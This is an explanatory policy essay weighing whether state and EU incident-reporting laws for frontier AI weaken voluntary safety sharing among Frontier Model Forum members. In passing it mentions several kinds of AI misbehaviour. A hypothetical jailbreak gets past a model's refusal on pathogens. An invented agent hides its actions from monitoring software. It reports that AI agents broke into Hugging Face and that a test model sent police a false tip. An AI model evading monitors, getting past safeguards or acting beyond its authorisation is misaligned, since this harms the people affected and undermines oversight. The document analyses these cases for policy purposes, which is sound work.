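# Mandatory Incident Reporting and Voluntary Safety Sharing Among AI Developers: Does One Weaken the Other?

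## How developers share incidents by choice and report them by law

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, find out about failures in those models before anyone else does. They share some of this knowledge voluntarily and some because the law requires it. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, signed an agreement to exchange safety findings with one another. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers to notify a public authority of certain incidents.

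Observers disagree about how mandatory reporting affects voluntary sharing. A legal duty to report might make companies more guarded with their rivals, so that the authorities gain a few formal notices while the industry loses a larger volume of frank exchange. Economists call this decline in voluntary effort crowding out. Or the duty might set a minimum level of disclosure for every covered developer, which would prevent any one company from taking what the others share while giving nothing. Judging between these views requires knowing what companies share and what they must report, and the two overlap rather little.

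In an invented case, set in the spring of 2027, a tester at a frontier developer finds a wording that gets past the model's refusal to help with dangerous pathogens. She sees in the logs that a customer found nearly the same wording four days earlier and received two answers, both partly wrong, before an unrelated spending cap ended the session. Nobody was harmed, and the company closes the gap in two days. Its engineers suspect that the wording would also work on rivals' models, because those models have similar safeguards.

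Safety engineers call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Outsiders might hear of it in two ways. First, the company may belong to a sharing club, a closed group of organisations that agree to exchange safety information. Its head of safety can then send the wording to counterparts at the other companies, who can try it on their own models the same afternoon. Second, the company's lawyers compare the event with the definition of a reportable incident, an event serious enough to trigger a reporting duty, a legal obligation to notify a public authority. If the event fits, a state office receives a notice within days.

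In this case, the lawyers would find no injury and no deception by the model under the laws of all three American states, and would close the file. No outsider would learn that the wording exists unless the head of safety wrote to the club or an employee spoke up.

### Why a developer might keep it quiet

The company's engineers must spend time writing an account for the club that others can follow. The account must also be candid to be useful. Candour here means how early, how fully and how frankly an organisation tells others what went wrong. The detail that would help rivals most, that the wording worked for four days before anybody noticed, is also the most embarrassing. Sharing the account creates legal exposure, the expected harm to the company if it reaches a regulator, a court or the press. Most of the benefit goes to others, because the company has already repaired its own model.

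Suppose a club has six members, each with one such finding. A member that shares its finding loses 3 units, and each of the other five gains 1. If everyone shares, each member gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. If no one shares, everyone ends at zero. But a member that free-rides, taking the others' findings while withholding its own, gains 5 and loses nothing. Withholding leaves a member 3 units better off whatever the others do, so each has a reason to withhold even though all would be better off if everyone shared than if no one did.

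The numbers are made up, and real companies have reasons to share that the calculation leaves out. A disaster at one developer would probably bring public anger and hasty regulation on all of them, so a company gains a little when its rivals close a gap. If that gain outweighs what the company loses by sharing, it will share without any prompting. Members also deal with one another repeatedly, and the others may stop responding to a company that never contributes. A club can in principle expel a member that only takes, whereas anyone can read published research. But members can punish only what they can see, and a company that withholds its near misses looks just like one that has had none.

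Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers are tempted to withhold findings from one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats the temptation as real. Its staff write in the issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the value of sharing falls quickly if participants fear regulatory penalty, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. The Forum has an interest in light regulation, however, and the brief describes this fear without counting the findings that members kept back. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes a finding that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some do not provide consistent and sufficient information. The legislators' complaint is similar, though it concerns published documents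 rather than private exchanges among developers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in July 2023 with a mandate to build trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. Before its information-sharing agreement, its staff tried out briefings on material that members had already published, such as several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI, and alerted researchers at the other firms. Sharing unpublished material was harder. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the staff spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers settling what firms might share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, according to *FMF Information Sharing*.

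All the member firms signed. The companies that piloted the exchange were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, with details of who is behind an attempt and what traces it leaves;
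- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, for example in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, in offensive cyber operations, or through acting autonomously.

The invented jailbreak belongs in the first category, and a blocked attempt to break into the company's servers would belong in the second. The third is the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that warns its rivals of an alarming new capability also reveals how far its own model has advanced.

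Members accept use limits, which restrict what they may do with shared material. The Forum permits nine uses. Five concern defence: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, strengthening safeguards, finding holes in one's own systems and planning the response to incidents. The other four are safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety guidance and the safe development of models, which includes generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model against a known safety gap. A company that receives the pathogen wording may therefore train its own model to refuse it, but it may not use a rival's account of a surprising capability to work out how to build the same thing. Compliance would be hard to check from outside, because engineers cannot unlearn what they read in a warning about a capability.

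The announcement and the 2026 brief both describe the sharing as voluntary, and neither mentions a minimum contribution, a deadline or a sanction for members who stay silent. The legal work went into making sharing safe for members. The Frontier Model Forum mentions protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. The agreement therefore reduces the disadvantage of sharing, the 3 in the calculation above, but apparently doesn't change the benefit of staying silent. The use limits also bind only the companies that accepted them, so they wouldn't restrict a regulator or a court that obtained a member's message.

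Governments do not currently take part in the exchange. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and wants to add other frontier companies and explore suitable sharing with government partners.

### What the laws require

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon amend it. The amendment came in January 2026 and became law in March, bringing New York's law close to California's. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes this as a remarkably rapid convergence. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) treats the amended text as final. Illinois then enacted SB 315, the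 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the three acts as apparently coordinated. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have extra obligations, and only they face civil penalties. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents but pays no fine under these acts if it fails to.

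The event that triggers a report is a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois define it in the same words, and the California definition, as the California State Assembly set it out in a committee analysis of the bill, matches them. Any of four events will do:

- somebody gains access to, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them has the model);
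- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

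Three of the four events require that somebody has already been harmed. Only the fourth, which concerns deception, covers near misses, and it has two limits. It excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, and the developer must judge whether the behaviour shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A cautious company and a relaxed one could interpret that phrase very differently.

The states set different reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders secured the shorter deadline and looser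 trigger in the final bargaining. Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from reasonable belief. Suppose that engineers find strong signs on a Monday morning that a model has been deceiving its monitors, but need two weeks to be sure. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on Thursday morning. In California, it would be due 15 days after discovery, and a company could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of the two weeks.

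All three states give developers 24 hours to warn the appropriate police or public safety agency if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, which makes the short deadlines somewhat easier to meet.

The report is brief. The form must have room for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. A state official can learn roughly what happened from this, but an engineer at a rival company would need much more detail to find out whether her own model had the same flaw.

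In Europe, the EU AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, who report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They have at most 15 days, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, the Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for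 a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The threshold for a "serious incident" in Europe is lower than the one for a "critical safety incident" in America. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, as is serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code also counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured.

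| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
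| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
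| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidentiality duty on authorities (Article 78) | Confidentiality duty on authorities (Article 78) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |
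| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | With the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet |

The American penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. One million dollars, the maximum for a first violation, is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as large. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over a missing report in California. New York and Illinois also create no private right to sue. A company that conceals an incident has more to fear from bad publicity than from the fine.

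#### What happens to a report

The laws affect the club most directly through their confidentiality rules, because a company's legal exposure depends on who can read its report and what they may do with it. In all three states, journalists and competitors cannot get the reports through public-records requests. But the reporting sections create no privilege, a legal rule that keeps material from being demanded or used in court, so they do not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding a report in a lawsuit. They also do not limit how the state may use the reports. Under the California section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may pass them to other government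 bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

Illinois combines reporting and enforcement most closely, because its Attorney General receives every report directly and is the only official who can sue for penalties. In Illinois and New York, a large developer can be penalized for departing from its own published safety framework, and an honest incident report may well contain evidence of such a departure. Other industries have tried to soften this conflict with what aviation calls a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report while still punishing recklessness and concealment. The state laws punish concealment but don't protect companies that report honestly from penalties. The closest protection is a good-faith exception, which covers only charges of making a false or misleading statement.

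Other developers learn very little about the incidents reported to states. California's emergency office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first such report as due on 1 January 2027, with another each January after that. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If a developer reported an incident in February 2027, its competitors would learn of it through California's summary in January 2028, without the company's name or anything that might compromise its security, and eleven months is a long delay when several companies share the same flaw.

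#### Other ways in which the authorities learn things

Besides incident reports, each state requires large developers to send the authority a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits by an independent firm. These audits will cover the developer's compliance with its framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Auditors may therefore come across near misses, though the law does not instruct them to pass these on.

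Authorities can also learn of risks from employees. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's amendment has no such section. Members of the public can also submit reports in all three states.

States may still require more reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists ensuring that the government receives enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could lower its reporting threshold without a new statute. The federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal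 Framework*. Under each of the state laws, a developer can comply by following a federal reporting rule if the state designates that rule as equivalent.

#### The clause on voluntary reports

Under SB 53, a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, meaning smaller ones. Illinois has the same clause and New York has none. The clause covers cases where a smaller model contributed to a death, but it does not mention near misses involving frontier models. A developer may still report such a near miss to the state, but it has no assurance that the report would be exempt from public-records requests. That exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss is by definition not one.

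### Where the duty and the club cover the same events

Mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing overlap only narrowly. If a jailbreak leads to a mass poisoning, the developer must report the harm to the state and may also send the jailbreak to the voluntary sharing group as a vulnerability. The state gets a short statement, while the group should get the technique itself, though the company's lawyers might stop engineers from sharing it in the week after the poisoning.

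Deception by a model is the other case that both voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting may cover, and the more likely one to arise. If an AI agent working on the developer's own code disguised its actions so that the monitoring software overlooked them, that could be a critical safety incident under the fourth category. It would also be a flaw, and arguably a capability of concern, of the kind the Forum's members agreed to share. The legal duty to report would depend on the developer's own judgement of how much the behaviour raises catastrophic risk. A frank message to the other members on the day of discovery would record what the developer knew and when, and in New York and Illinois the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from that knowledge. The Forum's brief warns against designing clubs in which taking part triggers a reporting obligation, and that worry is easiest to understand in this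 case.

Everything below that band is shared only within the club, if at all. This includes the pathogen wording, nearly every jailbreak that a company catches before anybody uses it to do damage, and break-ins that security staff repel. Under the three state laws, it even includes the successful theft of a frontier model's weights, until somebody dies or is injured because of it. A thief could hold a copy of the model for a year without the developer owing a critical-incident report to California, New York or Illinois, although other laws on data breaches might apply, and a signatory of the European Code would have five days to report the theft. Dangerous capabilities found in testing are not incidents either. The state learns of them in summary, through the periodic risk assessments and the transparency report, while the club's members can learn of them in detail and before release.

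The Forum's information-sharing agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum, but California law still requires them to report critical safety incidents.

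## The case that reporting duties make voluntary sharing less candid

The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange among developers, gives the plainest warning about mixing it with reporting. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum explains that members who share findings expect to receive findings in return, so the exchange depends on trust, while reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority. If taking part in the exchange exposes a company to reporting requirements, the staff write, organisations "will rationally limit what they share". On this account, sharing could stop without anyone acting in bad faith. The staff add that near misses belong in voluntary channels, and that broad legal definitions would discourage companies from passing on early warnings. Two days later, at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency,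 they warned about triggering reports to government, and the Forum's slides also stated that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

The Forum does not oppose reporting laws. It calls reporting and sharing complementary and asks legislators for narrow, precise definitions. But its members are the companies that the laws regulate, and narrow definitions would spare them work and embarrassment whether or not they protected voluntary sharing. Its brief is best read as a forecast by people who are well placed to predict the effect on sharing but have some reason to exaggerate it.

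It is also unclear how candid voluntary sharing is now. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Both accounts may be right, because confidential sharing leaves little public evidence. Supporters of a reporting duty suspect that the Forum's sharing was never going to yield much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that no amount of persuasion will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations.

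If the members do talk frankly, though, a reporting duty could make them more guarded in four ways. A message to the club may show that a report was due (the trigger). A court or regulator may demand the club's records (legal exposure). Compliance may take up the time and attention that went into sharing (substitution). And people who shared out of professional duty may come to see incidents as a matter for lawyers (motive). Each mechanism would leave different signs, and legislators could remove some of the mechanisms by drafting the rules differently.

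### The trigger

In the earlier example, an AI agent disguises its actions from the monitoring software while it works on its developer's own code. An engineer discovers this on a Monday and writes to the club that afternoon. She describes what the agent did and how her team caught it, and says she thinks it would do the same with more dangerous tools.

Her message is dated and gives her opinion of the event's severity, and both bear on whether and when the company had to report to the state. If the company's lawyers then spend two weeks deciding whether the event must be reported, her message is the best available evidence that the company missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

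A lawyer who foresees this will ask to read messages before they go out. He may hold her message until the company has decided whether to file, in which case the rivals get the warning late. Or he may let it go out at once without the opinion on severity, and the rivals won't know to put it ahead of their other work.

Recipients have a similar problem. If a rival searches its own logs after reading the warning, it may find the same behaviour, which may start its own reporting deadline. If it instead runs a test to provoke the behaviour, nothing it finds will be reportable, because elicited deception does not count. A very cautious company might therefore test its model without searching its logs, but testing is a poor way to learn what its agents have already done.

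At present, little of what the Forum's members share is reportable. Even some serious events apparently fall short of the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) from the think tank GovAI. GovAI wants legislators to extend the reporting duty to near misses. This would make it mandatory to report information that the Forum wants shared voluntarily, so the Forum's warning is much stronger against this proposal than against current laws.

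Federal agencies have already written definitions that a legislature could borrow. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The pathogen wording in the earlier example would therefore remain a matter for the club alone, because a customer was steering the model, but the definitions would cover most cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

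The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary practices with a reporting stage in which companies meet whatever legal duties apply and, separately, choose to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Forum could accept that division, but it might find the White House's plans harder to accept. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a new task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

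If the reporting trigger were making companies less candid, their messages about deceptive agents would reach the Forum later than their messages about jailbreaks, cluster just after the companies filed their reports, and include less about severity. Messages about repelled break-ins, which are not reportable, would not change. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so the Forum's staff could compare messages from the months before and after, but outsiders could not because the messages are confidential.

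The date on a company's message puts it at risk only if it files late or never files, and legislators may be happy to make late filing and not filing harder. That is a good reason to accept the risk for companies that conceal incidents, but a weaker one for companies that are honestly unsure whether they must file. Under the state laws' test of "materially increased" risk, a company could decide in good faith not to file and look, a year later, as though it had hidden something.

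The trigger cannot exist without a duty, but legislators decide what it covers. They could provide that a message to a club does not by itself start the reporting clock, or cannot be used to prove that a report was late. They could also allow more time to report. The Forum complains that deadlines often assume companies have finished analysing causes, which leads to premature reports. GovAI pairs its near-miss duty with trials of safe harbours, which shield companies from penalties in return for early and candid reports.

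### Legal exposure

Club records can be used in court against even a company that has reported everything on time. If the pathogen wording later contributes to a poisoning and the victims' families sue, their lawyers can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant documents. A message telling the club that the wording worked for four days before anybody noticed would be close to ideal evidence for the families, and the five other companies would also have copies.

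Hoefer makes the same point about reports to government. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. He thinks such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. He also describes how a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. It is hard to give a useful account of a failure without revealing how long it went unnoticed.

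Most of this exposure would remain without reporting laws, since plaintiffs in a state without one can demand the same records. But a reporting duty alerts an authority that something happened on a certain date, and an Attorney General who receives the report, as the one in Illinois will, may ask what else the company told anybody. The duty also creates a second account of the event. Lawyers will have shaped the report to the state, while an engineer will have written to the sharing group on the day of discovery, so the two will probably differ on some point. The difference looks bad even if both were honest guesses. A company can avoid it by not writing to the sharing group, since the law requires only the report to the state.

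Firms in cybersecurity describe such fears. *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, summarises an inspector general's finding that legal and competitive concerns, and worry about "regulatory consequences", have affected how private companies share threat information. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says in its guidance that companies are often unsure what they may share without breaching a legal duty or increasing their liability. Neither source measures how much information companies withheld.

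A better test may come in December 2026, when the current extension of legal protection for companies that share cyberattack data with federal agencies expires. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reports that 35 industry groups want Congress to renew it. They are lobbying for their own protection, so their warning is no better evidence than the Forum's. But if the protection lapsed and sharing fell sharply, that would show that legal exposure can reduce sharing even without a new reporting duty.

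Exposure would change what members of an AI club write down. They would switch to phone calls, or describe a technique in full but leave out when they found it and who knew. These changes would follow lawsuits more closely than filing deadlines. Written detail would probably drop sharply after a club message first appeared as evidence in court.

Legislators could reduce this exposure while keeping the reporting duty, because the duty is a minor source of it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from liability for taking part in a reporting framework. To help the club, such a rule would have to cover messages between companies as well as reports to the state. Its value would also depend on how courts interpreted it, as hospitals have found with medical privilege. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests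 anonymising and aggregating incident details and controlling who can see them. These measures would give limited protection in a club of six, because an account of a startling new capability may identify the company that has it.

### Substitution

From January 2027, an incident that qualifies under every reporting rule will require filings with five authorities, some due within days. The agencies behind the October practices would also like to be told. In the first week, probably only a handful of people at the company will understand what happened, and rivals would want to hear from those same people.

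This kind of paperwork can discourage people. *FLARE-AI* reports that researchers who look for flaws in AI systems said they often had to complete many separate forms asking for much the same information, and it argues that this burden likely reduces reporting. Those researchers were outsiders, however, and a developer with revenue above $500 million can afford to hire someone to fill in forms.

A developer cannot easily hire someone to care about sharing safety information. A safety team that has filed reports with four or five authorities may feel that it has told everyone who needed to know, although competitors will not see those reports.

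These two forms of substitution would look different to members of the sharing group. If staff were short of time, messages of every kind would drop around each filing, most sharply at companies with small safety teams, and extra staff would fix the problem. If companies felt that filing a report was enough, they would stop sharing the events they had reported but continue to share the rest.

Any duty takes up some time, so drafting cannot remove this mechanism entirely. It should be small under the current state laws, which require a short statement about rare events. A duty to report near misses would take far more time, because near misses are presumably much more common. A reporting duty could also encourage sharing, because most of the work in an incident report is finding out what happened, and a company legally required to do that can send the result to its rivals with little extra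 work. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, staff said that they would seek to make sharing compatible with incident-reporting channels where appropriate, and a common format would reduce the work further. But a common format would also make it easier for a regulator to compare the two accounts, so a reform that reduces substitution could make the trigger and legal exposure problems worse.

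### Motive

The oldest of these arguments comes from medicine. In *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary*, Cohen (2000), president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that helps to run a confidential programme for reporting medication errors, argued that people's reasons for reporting affect how much they disclose. He wrote that nurses and pharmacists who report by choice tell the whole story because they want to spare others the same mistake, while those required by law to report mainly want to protect themselves and meet the requirement, and so write less. He also thought it unworkable to require reports of near misses, so a purely mandatory system would lose them.

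Cohen also expected the duty to change who does the reporting. A serious error usually involves many people, and a law that requires a report has to make one of them responsible for it. He predicted that designated managers would get the job, and that they might be unwilling or unable to say more than the law required, even with legal protection. The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of safety who used to write to her counterparts at other developers the same day and now forwards the incident to the legal department.

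Cohen's evidence is a comparison of voluntary and mandatory reporting programmes. The voluntary programme, which he had an interest in defending, received about 1,000 reports a year, detailed enough to persuade manufacturers to print the maximum dose on the caps of cisplatin, a cancer drug. A 1990 federal law on medical devices had failed to get hospitals to report user errors, and states with mandatory programmes used the information almost exclusively to punish. This is a strong argument against replacing voluntary reporting with compulsory reporting, but a weaker one against adding a duty to report, because the two kinds of programme existed side by side and Cohen does not show that voluntary reports became fewer or less detailed as a result.

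Other medical evidence has a similar gap. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety*, a 2007 paper on software for reporting surgical errors, attributes "grave underreporting" to hospital systems that are typically both mandatory and non-anonymous. Because the two features occur together, it is impossible to tell which one kept staff from reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites signs of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. This suggests that a duty may fail to produce reports, but it does not show whether a duty discourages voluntary ones.

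Cohen thought amnesty, the usual remedy for fear of punishment, was insufficient. A mandatory programme may forgive those who report, but it often punishes those who do not, so he concluded that only a voluntary programme can offer freedom from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, offers European aviation as a counterexample. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a just culture and requires authorities to remove identifying details, and the paper suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act. These protections address the fear of being punished for reporting, but not Cohen's point that a duty needs a penalty for silence. The text of the regulation also cannot show whether people still speak frankly under such rules.

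The argument is also somewhat weaker for AI companies than for hospitals. The state laws place the duty on the company, so an engineer who says nothing does not face the penalties that Cohen feared for nurses. Sharing among the Forum's members was also already deliberate before the laws arrived, since their lawyers had negotiated what they could say. But those terms only permit sharing. An engineer still decides whether to mention the four days in which nobody noticed, and her sense of what she owes her colleagues elsewhere could matter a good deal to that decision.

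If the duty were eroding that sense, messages would become shorter and more formal, even about near misses that no law covers, and lawyers would write more of them. Safe harbours and longer deadlines should restore candour if companies fear only triggering the duty or legal exposure, but they would not restore it in this case. Redrafting the law could do little to help, because the harm would come from having a duty at all.

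## The case that a reporting duty ends free-riding in sharing clubs

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a summary of the attack, although it arguably had no legal duty to do so. Commentators wanted to know more, such as how hard the test environment had been to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Arnold and Llerena (2026) list a dozen such questions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. A company that kept quiet about a similar incident would not face these questions. Arnold and Llerena add that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

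Chemical companies had the same problem with pollution. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that a clean company may gain nothing by publishing detailed figures, because outsiders cannot compare it with competitors that publish none. At worst, activists target the company that published because it is the one they can examine.

Arnold and Llerena write about disclosure to governments and the public. A private message to a club attracts less attention, but it carries a smaller version of the same penalty. A member that admits it missed a jailbreak for four days shows its rivals how slow its monitoring is without learning how slow theirs is. Supporters of a reporting duty think members are rarely candid because the law does not require candour from everyone.

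### What changes when everybody must report

If every large developer has to report, outsiders can infer less from any one developer's report. Concealing a reportable incident also becomes illegal, so silence is no longer the safe option. And a company that has already told the authorities loses less by telling its rivals too, so the duty should lower the private cost of sharing, the 3 units in the earlier calculation. This would relieve a worry that Kolt and colleagues describe in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, that developers may hesitate to take on business risks without assurance that their competitors will be similarly exposed.

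The events of summer 2026 partly fit this account. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Coming forward was presumably easier once OpenAI had drawn most of the attention. But the other firms apparently came forward without a legal requirement. Some may not have known about their own incidents, and a duty to report would not have changed that.

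A duty also reaches companies that a club cannot. Lenox points out that a trade association can expel a member that ignores its rules, but antitrust law stops the members from punishing a company that never joined. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that such a company can still enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership, such as the results of lobbying.

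Kolt and colleagues propose to prevent free-riding by sharing information only with developers that contribute it. This gives companies a reason to join, but a developer that stays out misses warnings about flaws in its own systems, and its users bear the risk. A legal duty to report makes developers contribute without cutting any of them off from those warnings.

However, that contribution goes to officials, and under the state laws rivals see only a yearly anonymised summary. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies, and GovAI wants reporting rules to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. Without a step like these, a reporting duty makes silent companies contribute but does little for the companies that have been sharing information with them.

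Reports to an authority could also help members notice when one of them is withholding incidents. Members now have little evidence of this, and outsiders have less. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, found it unclear how the Forum's agreement works in practice. Suppose California's summary for 2027 counts four cases of models deceiving their developers, but the club's members heard about only two. Unless developers outside the club reported the other two, at least one member withheld them. The members would not know who, but they could ask each company directly.

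### The threat of stricter rules

Economists and political scientists often attribute industry self-regulation to companies' fear of the law. Lenox calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on companies to police themselves, and Nash finds that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe. If AI developers expect that stricter rules will follow if voluntary sharing fails, they have a reason to make it succeed.

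A new law would apply to every company, including those that shared, so each would prefer that the others do the work of preventing it. According to Lenox, the economists Segerson and Dawson argue that some firms will take part anyway, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation they expect if the effort collapses.

The threat of a strict law can keep a sharing club going without ending free-riding. In an invented example, a strict law would cost each of six companies 10 units, contributing properly to the club costs 3, and legislators will hold off as long as four companies contribute. If exactly four do, none of them gains by stopping, because stopping saves 3 but brings on a law that costs 10. The other two contribute nothing and still avoid the law.

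It also works only if legislators would really hold off, but stricter rules are plausible. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation.

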